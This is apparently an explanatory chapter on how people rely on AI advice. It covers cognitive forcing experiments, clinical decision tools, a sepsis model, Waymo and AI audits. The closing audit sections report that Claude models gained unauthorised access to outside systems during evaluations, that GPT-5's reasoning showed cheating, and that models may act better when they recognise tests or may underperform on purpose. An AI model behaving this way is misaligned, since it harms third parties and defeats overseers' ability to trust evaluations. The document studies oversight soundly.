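A person who sees advice immediately may never work out her own answer. *Cognitive forcing* interrupts her so that she thinks about the problem before accepting the advice. Doctors and pilots had long used versions of it, such as checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice.

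They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others used one of three forcing designs: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, or answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds while a message told them that the AI was processing the image. The researchers analysed results from 199 people. For the choice of which ingredient to remove, they were:

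| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 72% of the time with immediate advice and 67% with forcing, so they rejected some good advice as well as bad. Vasconcelos and colleagues make the same observation about this experiment. They interpret forcing as reducing the effort people save by accepting the AI's answer, because it makes them work on the problem anyway.

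Later tests have had mixed results. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs failed especially for people who scored low on *need for cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing may have made people more inclined to accept automated advice.

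The question people are asked to consider may matter more than the interruption itself. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some of the 214 participants had to identify assumptions behind the plan. Others had to work out how the result would differ if one important step changed, and a third group did both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Asking both questions had no further benefit and may have been worse. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a designer who followed their preferences would have chosen the less effective question.

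Forcing takes time as well as effort. In a department that sees 200 patients a day, a forced 30-second wait for each would take up 100 minutes of nurses' time, which might do more good if spent checking the infants.

### Disclaimers and hidden answers

Many chatbots display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Bo, Wan and Anderson, in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared this kind of notice with two other ways of presenting advice from GPT-4o. One highlighted the words where the model's uncertainty was highest. The other gave an argument but left people to work out the answer it supported.

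About 400 people answered two hard LSAT logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They always answered before seeing the advice, which was itself a form of cognitive forcing, and could then revise. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions right about half the time. When a person's first answer to a logic question differed from the advice, the results were:

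| Advice | Followed when right | Rejected when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 44% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer left implicit | 58% | 63% |

Highlighting and implicit answers helped people reject wrong advice. They also seemed to make people reject more right advice, although this increase was not statistically significant. Whether the methods reduce mistakes overall depends on how often the AI is wrong. Implicit answers raised the rejection rate by an estimated 19 percentage points for wrong advice and 8 for right advice. If these estimates are accurate and both kinds of mistake matter equally, implicit answers reduce mistakes only when more than 8/(8 + 19), or about 30%, of the advice that people disagree with is wrong. For highlighting, the figure is about 44%. A method that seems to reduce mistakes when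 half the advice is wrong could therefore increase them with a more accurate model.

Underreliance was clearer in the jar task, where people who received an implicit answer had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. They moved at least slightly towards helpful advice 67% of the time, compared with 91% for people who saw the number. Relative to the time they spent on their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who received ordinary advice.

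The disclaimer added almost no time and was the only method that significantly improved the balance between following right advice and following wrong advice, though only on the logic questions. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups. The disclaimer reminded people to verify the information, but the researchers had asked them not to consult other sources, so if it helped, it was probably by making them reread the question or the argument.

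A disclaimer on every answer may also stop working. Bo and colleagues warn of *alarm fatigue*, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unnecessary, and suggest showing the disclaimer only when errors are especially likely. The session, at about ten minutes, was too short to test this. On the logic questions, participants' confidence rose more when they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice than when they had chosen correctly, which is a reason not to rely on people's own sense of whether they chose well.

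### When the advice is almost always wrong

All these experiments required people to give an answer. Outside the laboratory, a person who doesn't know can usually say so, and an unsure nurse can ask a doctor. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice makes them less willing to admit that they don't know.

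Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would tend to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time. In four experiments some participants could ask for its answer, and in the fifth the answer appeared automatically.

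In the second experiment, people without the AI said "I don't know" or left the answer blank 44% of the time, compared with 3% for people who could consult it. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of questions correctly without the AI and 9.2% with it. People with the AI attempted more questions but got fewer right, so its advice must have displaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right. In one experiment, people also rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and the average was 29.6 without the AI and 75.9 with it.

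These effects occurred even when people did not choose to ask for advice. When the advice appeared automatically and nothing was at stake, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%.

### Paying people to be right

Three of the experiments also tested incentives. Some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. In the fourth of the five experiments, a reminder of these payments appeared with every question:

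| | "I don't know" | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

People asked for the AI's advice less often when money was at stake, on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. They answered correctly more often and declined to answer more often, but still did much worse than people without the AI. At these rates, people with the AI would lose about 36 cents over six questions and people without it about 3 cents. Anyone who declined every question would lose nothing.

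Part of the reason may be that payment gives people a motive to be careful but doesn't tell them anything about the AI. When gains and losses are equal, a person should answer whenever she thinks she is more than 50% likely to be right. In the experiment that measured confidence, people with both the AI and payment had an average confidence of 73.5. If they meant this as a probability, they would have expected to gain an average of 4.7 cents per question by answering. They trusted the AI too much, and a warning about its record on such questions might have corrected that better than a larger payment.

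This doesn't explain everything, because people who were paid but had no AI also answered too readily. They declined only 21% of questions in that experiment, although their average confidence was 37.7. A heavier penalty might make both groups more careful. If a wrong answer cost 40 cents and a right one still earned 10, a person would need to be more than 80% sure to expect a gain from answering. Marcoccia and colleagues tested only small payments and say that the effect of larger stakes, or of risks to reputation, is unknown.

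Payment should also work better where people can check an answer. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, a more valuable right answer justifies more checking, as long as checking doesn't take too much effort. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked for the answers elsewhere, so we can't tell from their results whether payment led people to check more or only to guess more without the AI.

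### From always-wrong advice to ordinary use

Marcoccia and colleagues used AI advice that was almost always wrong to make blind acceptance easier to distinguish from sensible use. When an AI is usually right, people should say "I don't know" less often after consulting it, so a drop in those answers could reflect either. When the advice is almost always wrong, the drop can't come from people recognising good advice. The experiments therefore show that a plausible answer can be enough to stop people from saying "I don't know", even when the answer is false and they would have done better without it.

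These results do not show that people were foolish to accept the advice. Someone who has received many right answers from chatbots has a reason to expect another, and Hullman and colleagues recommend judging a decision by the information the person had, which would include that experience. The results also do not show how well people distinguish right advice from wrong, because almost none of the advice was right. Dratsch and colleagues' experiment with radiologists is more informative about this, since most of the suggestions in it were right.

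The fall in accuracy is also specific to this AI. Suppose that people who receive a right answer from an AI give that answer 85% of the time, and that people who receive a wrong one are right 9.2% of the time, as in these experiments. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, their accuracy is

0.85*a* + 0.092(1 − *a*)

This exceeds the unaided 27.5% whenever *a* is above about 24%. An AI that was right on half of such questions would raise accuracy to about 47%, but it would still lead people to confidently state many falsehoods.

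Marcoccia and colleagues also put their six questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All three failed on the hardest, which asked what vehicle a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right on the others. Nobody has tested whether people are as unwilling to say "I don't know" when the advice is usually right. Researchers could vary the AI's accuracy between groups, tell some participants how accurate it is, and compare how often people decline to answer after right and wrong advice.

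## Observations of systems in use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a single session, and a wrong answer cost participants a few cents or nothing. *Missing Pieces*, the study of gig drivers, points out that even experiments about medicine or finance can't expose people to the real consequences of their choices. Outside the laboratory, a driver who follows a poor recommendation loses an evening's income. A clinician who has used a tool for three months also knows her job well and has had time to see the tool fail.

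Researchers who study systems in use have less control than they would in an experiment. If a hospital introduces a triage tool and hires ten nurses in the same month, nobody can tell which change shortened the waits. Researchers also often can't tell whether a prediction was correct. Suppose the tool predicts that a patient will need intensive care, the nurse assigns triage level 2, and a doctor treats the patient within minutes. The patient recovers on an ordinary ward. The prediction looks wrong in the hospital's records, although it may be the reason the patient recovered.

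### Gig drivers over a week

*Missing Pieces* describes a study that recruited 51 people in September 2023 who drove for services such as Uber and DoorDash in four American cities. A scheduling tool recommended hours to work and estimated what each driver would earn, based on the average earnings of drivers in the same city at those hours a month earlier. The tool was much simpler than a learning system, but the drivers still had to decide how far to believe it. They used it on seven days within a two-week period and were free to ignore its advice.

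Each driver saw one of four displays. Two gave only average earnings, and a third added a pessimistic and an optimistic figure. The fourth gave the same range of figures with hedged wording, describing what "a driver following this schedule" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

| Display | Trust before first use (out of 5) | Drivers who finished all seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly and hourly averages | 3.34 | 6 of 13 |
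| Daily and hourly averages | 3.63 | 10 of 14 |
| Ranges | 4.18 | 7 of 12 |
| Ranges with hedged wording | 3.37 | 11 of 12 |

Ranges raised trust before anyone had worked a shift with the tool, but the hedged wording removed that increase. Over the week, trust and reliance also seemed to grow faster with ranges than with plain averages, though neither difference was statistically significant (*p* = 0.07 and 0.06).

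The researchers suggest that ranges helped because drivers could plan with them. One driver who usually beat the average treated the average as his minimum. The hedge made drivers think about other drivers, which was less useful, and one driver could not believe that anybody would work for $4 or $5 an hour. This explanation rests on interviews with seven people, only one of whom had seen ranges without the hedge.

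On the first day, drivers who thought the estimate had been accurate trusted the tool much more than those who didn't, but this difference shrank over the following days. Average trust rose over the week among the drivers who finished, but 17 of the 51 did not. Drivers who had lost faith in the tool had the most reason to leave, so the rise may not hold for drivers in general.

It is also unclear whether the extra trust in ranges was deserved. The researchers measured accuracy by asking drivers whether they had earned about as much as the tool estimated. Drivers can more easily answer yes when the estimate is a range, because a driver who earns $14 an hour has missed an estimate of $18 but not one of $12 to $18.

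### Quiz players and their AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied a quiz tournament, where the correct answers were known. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, played 24 matches alongside 16 AI agents built by entrants in an open competition. The teams knew the agents only by nicknames such as "Magicarp", so they had to judge them by playing with them. A tournament is not a workplace, and the question writers deliberately targeted known weaknesses of both people and AI, but the players were skilled and wanted to win.

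An AI teammate could interrupt some questions and answer by itself. A wrong interruption lost the team five points and shut it out of the question. Teams could prevent this by muting the agent for the rest of the game. One agent interrupted after the opening words of a question, which described a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, and answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately muted the agent.

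Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have with their agents always active, and those eight gained an estimated 79% of what perfect foresight would have earned them. But in 73% of cases, teams muted an agent later than they should have. In another 18%, they muted one too early, by an average of almost ten questions in a game of twenty, giving up on a useful agent after a few mistakes.

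On other questions, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

| | Share right |
|---|---|
| Players' first answer | 42.8% |
| Answer of one of the two agents, chosen at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two agents | 77.6% |
| Final answer | 81.7% |

The players' final answers were better than those they would have got by always picking the right agent. Gor and colleagues put overreliance at 1.7% and underreliance at 3.9%, far below the rates in most laboratory studies.

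The rules of the game explain part of this success. In about half of cases, the players had no answer or little confidence in their own. They then adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. Teams lost no points for a wrong answer at this stage, so a team without its own answer risked no points by adopting the AI's. Paid participants in the film-question experiments lost money for each wrong answer, so the same habit would have been expensive when the AI was usually wrong.

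Teams did much worse when one agent agreed with their wrong first answer. In those cases, they failed to adopt a right answer from the other agent 64.5% of the time.

Players switched from a wrong answer to a right one 12% more often when explanations cited specific clues from the question. This fits the laboratory finding that explanations help when people can use them to check an answer, because a player can compare a cited clue with the question in seconds. But Gor and colleagues warn that their design can't show cause, because nobody assigned explanations at random. An agent that cites good evidence may also be more accurate or have had easier questions. Explanations also seem to have prompted few of the revisions. A researcher who watched recordings of the matches attributed 54.8% of revised answers to agreement between the agents, 35.0% to the players' own knowledge, and only 4.4% to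 explanations.

Right answers tended to come with explanations that were coherently reasoned and showed an understanding of the question, but players tended to choose explanations that contained quotations or repeated the question's wording. Citing evidence was the only feature among the strongest predictors of both right answers and players' choices.

Players improved with practice. When the two agents disagreed, teams at first picked the right one only 27.1% of the time, which is worse than chance, but by the end they picked it 75.0% of the time. Each game had its own set of questions, so the choice may have been easier in later games. Still, the improvement is much larger than the slow adjustment of beliefs that researchers observed in the laboratory.

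### Clinicians and red alerts

Evidence from routine medical care is scarce. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a review of 50 studies, found that only 12 involved live or prospective use. Four reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12% to 38%. A hospital can't learn much from those rates alone, because a clinician who overrides 38% of alerts might be catching a poor tool's mistakes or ignoring a good one.

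A recent trial in Kenya tested AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check clinical officers' notes as they write them, at clinics run by the company Penda Health. Clinical officers provide much of the country's primary care and train for three years instead of taking a medical degree. The tool responds with green, yellow or red, and red means something in the notes looks wrong or harmful. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinician who credits the tool with helping her catch an illness in a child who, she said, "would have just gone home".

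To find out how typical such cases are, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The trial ran from April to July 2025, and its main analysis covered 9,347 patients. An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and how the officers responded.

| Panel's finding | Share of 1,000 red alerts |
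|---|---|
| *Quality of the advice* | |
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 91.8% |
| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 4.2% |
| *What the officer did* | |
| Followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Followed it in part | 57.3% |
| Did not follow it | 23.2% |
| *Panel's view of the officer's decision* | |
| Justified | 28.4% |
| Not justified | 71.6% |

The last two rows cover every decision, including decisions to follow the advice, so they don't give the share of overrides that were right, but the panel's ratings allow a rough limit. The panel rated 918 pieces of advice as safe and appropriate and 82 as neutral or worse. Officers rejected 232 pieces. Even if those included all 82 of the weaker ones, at least 150 of the rejected pieces (65%) were safe and appropriate.

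Following only part of the advice seems to have been a large part of the problem. The panel criticised 716 decisions, of which at most 427 (232 + 195) were outright rejections or full acceptances, so in at least 289 the officer had followed only some of the advice. Some of these officers may have had reasons they didn't record in the notes, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test.

When researchers know the right answers, they can check directly whether people were right to override a system. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* did this with ear images outside routine care. When clinicians initially disagreed with the AI, their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted its answer and 31.7% of those where they rejected it.

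An earlier rollout of almost the same tool at Penda's clinics suggests why officers ignore good advice. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. The rate was about the same in a comparison group of officers, for whom the tool ran in the background without showing alerts, so the alerts were changing very little. Penda's staff found that the tool often responded slowly. They had also learned in testing that officers found it awkward to reverse a plan they had already explained to the patient, so an officer may ignore an alert at that point even if she believes it.

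Penda made the tool faster and asked officers to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards. It also coached them and showed each officer how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of red alerts left unresolved fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. The tool's estimated reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, paid for this evaluation and took part in the analysis.

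This pressure to comply helped because most alerts were good. With a worse tool it would do harm, because ranking how often staff leave alerts unresolved counts a correct override as a failure. It also doesn't help with errors the tool misses. Doctors who reviewed the notes from the rollout found treatment errors in about a third of the visits where the tool's final output on treatment was green.

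In the randomised trial, where nobody added incentives to use the tool, treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. Experts gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of officers with the tool, but those officers were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly for patients with fever. Better notes may explain some of the higher ratings, because the tool prompts officers to record more.

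### A sepsis model tested by outsiders

The Kenyan alerts were mostly worth following, but hundreds of American hospitals used a sepsis model whose alerts performed much worse than its developer's figures suggested. Epic, which sells medical records software, built the model to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis. The model's calculations were proprietary, so hospitals had to rely on Epic's account of its accuracy or test it themselves.

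*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared the scores of Epic's sepsis model with patient outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals, where the model was already scoring patients every 15 minutes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.63 at separating patients who developed sepsis from those who didn't. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

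Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the researchers' alert threshold, the model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays and caught 843 of the sepsis cases, or 33%. Only 12% of the alerts would have been right. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to most of the patients the model caught. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 alerts.

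Part of the gap comes from the cutoff time for counting scores. When Wong and colleagues also counted scores from the first three hours after sepsis began, the result rose to 0.80, within Epic's range. Once doctors suspect sepsis, they order tests and drugs, which are entered in the record. A model whose score rises at that point can look accurate even if its alerts come too late to be useful.

A nurse who believed Epic's figures would probably have trusted these alerts too much. Seven in eight were false, so a nurse who knew this would have been right to look for other evidence before acting, and a high override rate on her ward could have reflected good calibration. The study covered one health system and the model version it used in 2018 and 2019, so it doesn't show how well later versions perform.

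### Waymo's average and the freeway closure

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans…* (2026), the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. On November 11, 2026, California barred the cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted.

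Both facts can be true because the 82% is an average over every kind of driving. Take the human rate of injury crashes per mile as 1 in all conditions. Suppose that 1% of Waymo's miles involve some unusual situation in which its cars crash twice as often as people do, and that they crash 84% less often everywhere else. Their overall rate is then

(0.99 × 0.16) + (0.01 × 2) ≈ 0.18

This is still 82% below the human rate. The numbers in this example are invented, and Waymo's cars may be no more likely than people to crash near roadworks. But the published average can't rule out a higher crash rate there, because a rare situation hardly affects the average.

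An injury-crash rate also leaves out dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. By Waymo's account, the freeway incidents would not add to the count, but they would still have given a police officer at the closure good reason to trust the cars less.

Waymo ran the cars, analysed the crashes and produced the 82% figure itself, and it has a commercial interest in the result. The figure may still be right, but judging it requires knowing who the comparable human drivers were and whether they drove on similar roads at similar times.

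California's response was specific in Lee and See's sense. The state withdrew its trust from freeway driving, where the cars had failed. On November 18 the cars were still running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. A passenger would find it harder to be this specific, because fifty uneventful rides across town teach them something about how the cars handle ordinary streets but almost nothing about closed freeways.

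### Why stated trust is a poor guide to behaviour

*Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli et al., 2026) reports a survey of a representative sample of 488 people in Germany about using generative AI for legal consultation, such as asking a chatbot about a dispute, and for mediation, in which a system proposes a settlement. Respondents named many risks and benefits of each use and weighed them against one another. The European Union's AI Act classes mediation as high-risk but not consultation, although bad advice from a chatbot could also cause someone to lose a case.

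Answers like these help a regulator learn which risks people are willing to accept, but they are less useful for predicting what people will do. A tenant who disapproves of legal chatbots may still ask one about an eviction notice if she can't afford a lawyer.

*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (Pal, Duddu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight graduate students in computer science. The students considered teaching assistants more reliable than AI, but asked them for help less often because they feared looking incompetent. They used AI heavily even though they expected it to make mistakes. It was available at two in the morning, and one student liked being able to check things "without anyone judging me".

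Pal and colleagues suggest that trust and reliance may operate independently in education. Eight interviews can't establish that, especially since the students described their own habits and nobody recorded what they did. But the gig drivers' ratings also suggest that trust and reliance are only weakly related. The drivers' trust accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their reliance, compared with about 18% in the laboratory study of language-model explanations. The drivers' figure may be too low because the researchers counted leaving the study as relying less, and some drivers might have left only because they were tired of the daily surveys.

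Someone can sensibly rely more on the source she trusts less. Suppose a right answer is worth 10 points to a student, who thinks a teaching assistant is right 90% of the time and an AI 70%. If we subtract 4 points for the embarrassment and waiting involved in asking the assistant, and 1 point for asking the AI, she can expect a net 5 points from the assistant and 6 from the AI.

- Teaching assistant: (0.9 × 10) − 4 = 5 points
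- AI: (0.7 × 10) − 1 = 6 points

She asks the AI. If a warning persuaded her that the AI was right only 65% of the time, its value would fall to 5.5 points and she would still ask it. If she could ask the assistant anonymously, and this reduced the penalty for asking to 2 points, the assistant would be worth 7 points and she would ask the assistant instead. Pal and colleagues recommend such anonymous channels.

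People don't usually make such a calculation each time. Benk and Sokol point out that people often settle on a strategy in advance, such as following a routine or delegating to an AI, to save effort. A student who always opens a chatbot first may keep doing so for months after her opinion of it has changed.

Surveys can also differ from behaviour because a trust rating usually covers a whole system, while people decide whether to rely on it case by case. A clinical officer who rates AI Consult four out of five may follow its advice about a missing blood-pressure reading and ignore its advice about an antibiotic, and her rating would not predict either choice.

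## Audits, disclosure and review by outsiders

Researchers were able to find the gap between Epic's figures for its sepsis model and the model's performance on the wards because they had tens of thousands of patient records to check it against. Few hospitals could run such a study, and no nurse or patient could. People who can't run one can still have good reason to trust a system if someone else has examined it and would have reported serious faults, but they then need a reason to trust the examiner.

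### What a passed audit is worth

An *audit* is an examination of a system or its developer by someone other than the team that built it. A pass is good evidence only if a bad system would probably have failed. Let *f* be the chance, before the audit, that a tool has a dangerous flaw, and *c* the share of flawed tools that the auditor catches. If the auditor passes every sound tool, then

P(flawed | passed) = *f*(1 − *c*) / (*f*(1 − *c*) + 1 − *f*)

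Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that a triage tool has such a flaw.

| Flawed tools the auditor catches | Chance of a flaw after a pass |
|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 1.1% |
| 3 in 10 | 7.2% |
| None | 10% |

All three auditors would issue the same certificate. To judge how far to trust it, the hospital needs some idea of how skilled the auditor is, how much the developer let her see, and whether she could report bad results without harming her own interests.

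### Cards, certificates, safety arguments and audits

A *model card* is a short document in which a developer describes a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. A *system card* does the same for a whole product, including the safeguards around the model. In *certification*, a separate body checks a product or a company's procedures against a written standard. In a structured *safety argument*, a developer starts from the claim that a system is safe enough, divides that claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each.

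| | What someone examines | Who examines it | Usual access | Who usually pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model or system card | Performance, uses and limits | The developer | Full, but readers see only what the developer publishes | The developer |
| Certification | Whether a product or procedure meets a standard | A certification body | Documents, with some tests or visits | The developer |
| Safety argument | Whether the evidence supports a claim about risk | The developer, sometimes with outside reviewers | Full for the developer; reviewers see what it shares | The developer |
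| Outside audit | Whatever the auditor's terms or the law allow | An independent organisation or public body | Anything from outputs to company records | The developer, a customer, a government or donors |

A model card could include what the triage nurse needs to know about infants, but the developer decides whether to test the tool separately on infants and whether to publish the result. A certificate shows only that the tool meets the standard's requirements. If the standard requires a procedure for handling complaints, the developer of a certified tool may have an excellent one while the tool still performs badly on infants.

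Safety arguments are useful for harms that nobody can count because they haven't happened yet. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains one about *misalignment*, which means a model pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Its eight main claims include that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. Listing the claims separately lets a critic accept one and reject another. The report also includes a review by Claude, which is Anthropic's own model and so not an outside reviewer.

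### Error profiles as a trigger for disclosure

When a system makes many similar decisions, people can count its errors. Cofone and Strandburg want the law to require an *error profile* for every such system that matters to society. The profile would give the rate of each kind of error for the whole population and for each significant group. They argue that publishing these rates would not help applicants game the system or competitors copy it, so the usual reasons for secrecy do not apply.

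They give the example of a system with an overall error rate of 10% that is right for 97% of one group and 65% of another. Those figures fit together if about 22% of people are in the second group. Here is how a lender with 1,000 applicants might produce them:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |
| Wrongly refused | 12 | 60 | 72 |
| Wrongly approved | 11 | 17 | 28 |
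| Right decisions | 97% | 65% | 90% |

Applicants who read only that the system is 90% accurate would not learn that more than a quarter of group B are wrongly refused. Under Cofone and Strandburg's proposal, the process could run like this:

1. The lender publishes the table, explains how it estimated the errors, and reports how well its data represent each group.
2. The gap between the groups creates a presumption against the lender, which must justify it. Perhaps it had few past records for group B. It may also have tolerated the wrongful refusals because a default costs it money, while it hardly notices a good borrower it turned away.
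3. If the justification is poor, a regulator requires more detail, such as the sources of the training data, the outcome the model predicts, or code with the sensitive parts removed.
4. Anything that could help people game or copy the system goes to an auditor, agency or court that must keep it confidential.

The lender could still be treating groups unfairly even if its model were equally accurate for each. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, had similar overall error rates for black and white defendants. But it more often wrongly predicted that black defendants would reoffend, and more often wrongly predicted that white defendants would not. Cofone and Strandburg trace such patterns to incentives. A police department that buys crime-prediction software will complain about a crime the software missed, but the people it wrongly flags have no say in the purchase.

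The row for wrongful refusals is the hardest to fill in, because the lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg suggest reviewing a sample of cases more intensively to estimate the right decisions. They also treat a missing error profile as a warning, and suggest that policymakers might ban a system if its operator has no information about its errors.

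Small groups create the opposite problem, false alarms. If a system is right 90% of the time for everyone, it will get three or more decisions wrong in about 7% of groups of ten people. A regulator who checks 20 such groups has a 77% chance of finding at least one that looks this bad. These false alarms are tolerable if the regulator's first response is only to ask for an explanation, which is a good reason to disclose in stages. The lender also calculates its own error profile and benefits from a flattering one, so somebody else still has to check the figures.

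### What each kind of access adds

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has examined systems from several developers on very different terms. Its reviews give some idea of what an auditor gains from deeper access, though they are individual cases rather than controlled comparisons.

An auditor with access to *outputs only* sends a model tasks and reads the results, as a customer could. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 mainly in this way, on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model completed some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR had hoped to find an upper limit to the model's abilities but could not, and concluded that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. Such tests can prove that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but its failures are evidence of a limit only if it was trying.

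Access to a model's internals, including its private written reasoning, can help auditors establish whether it underperformed on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an AI review of the reasoning of GPT-5, an OpenAI model. The review helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, and also found many instances of cheating. Such reasoning is imperfect evidence because models often leave out what influenced their answers, and tools for reading the network itself are still too limited to fill the gaps.

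*Training data and methods* affect how an auditor should interpret everything else. In Cofone and Strandburg's example, if the operator of a child-welfare system discloses that its data came from state databases, court records and social workers' notes, outsiders can check whether some kinds of family are overrepresented. With a language model, the auditor also needs to know what training rewarded. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses how Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure during training. If training rewarded reasoning that looked acceptable, finding such reasoning is weaker evidence than an auditor might think.

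*Company records* can reveal things that no test of the finished model would. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff found a fourth incident in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search that followed. The company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious.

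Anthropic found the fourth incident itself, but might not have done so without having to prepare for METR. The episode also shows the risk of letting a company select the records its auditor sees. Anthropic had accidentally missed the transcripts in its first search, and an auditor who received only the results of that search would have missed them too.

Records can also show whether safeguards were switched on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not covered the contractor chats for eleven months. An outsider who tested only the public product could not have found this.

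Auditors can sometimes learn a lot just by asking the company questions. Before METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist of questions about matters that could have made the test results misleading. METR considered its results more reliable after reading the answers. Asking takes little effort, but it helps only to the extent that the company knows the answers and gives them truthfully.

### When a model can recognise a test

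Test results are poor evidence about ordinary use if a system behaves differently when tested. Large language models can often detect signs that a situation is artificial, such as an invented company or an opportunity to misbehave that appears too conveniently. A model that detects these signs may behave better than it would elsewhere, a problem known as *evaluation awareness*. This can happen without any plan to deceive, since training may have rewarded extra caution on inputs that look like exercises.

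Suppose an auditor's tests would otherwise catch nine in ten dangerously flawed models, but half the time a flawed model recognises the whole set of tests and behaves well. The catch rate then falls from 90% to 45%, and by the formula for a passed audit, the chance that a model that passes is flawed rises from 1.1% to 5.8%. More tests of the same kind would not help, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others.

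In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage work. Its main disagreement with Anthropic was that evaluation awareness may have weakened the results of the alignment tests. Anthropic listed the same problem among the limitations of its August report and accepted that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. An auditor can respond by making tests more realistic. With access to more than the model's outputs, an auditor can also study records of real use or look inside the model for signs that it has identified a test.

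A model can also be told that it is in a simulation when its actions have real effects. In the four cybersecurity incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had given Claude access to the open internet, so behaviour that would have been harmless in a simulation affected real organisations.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

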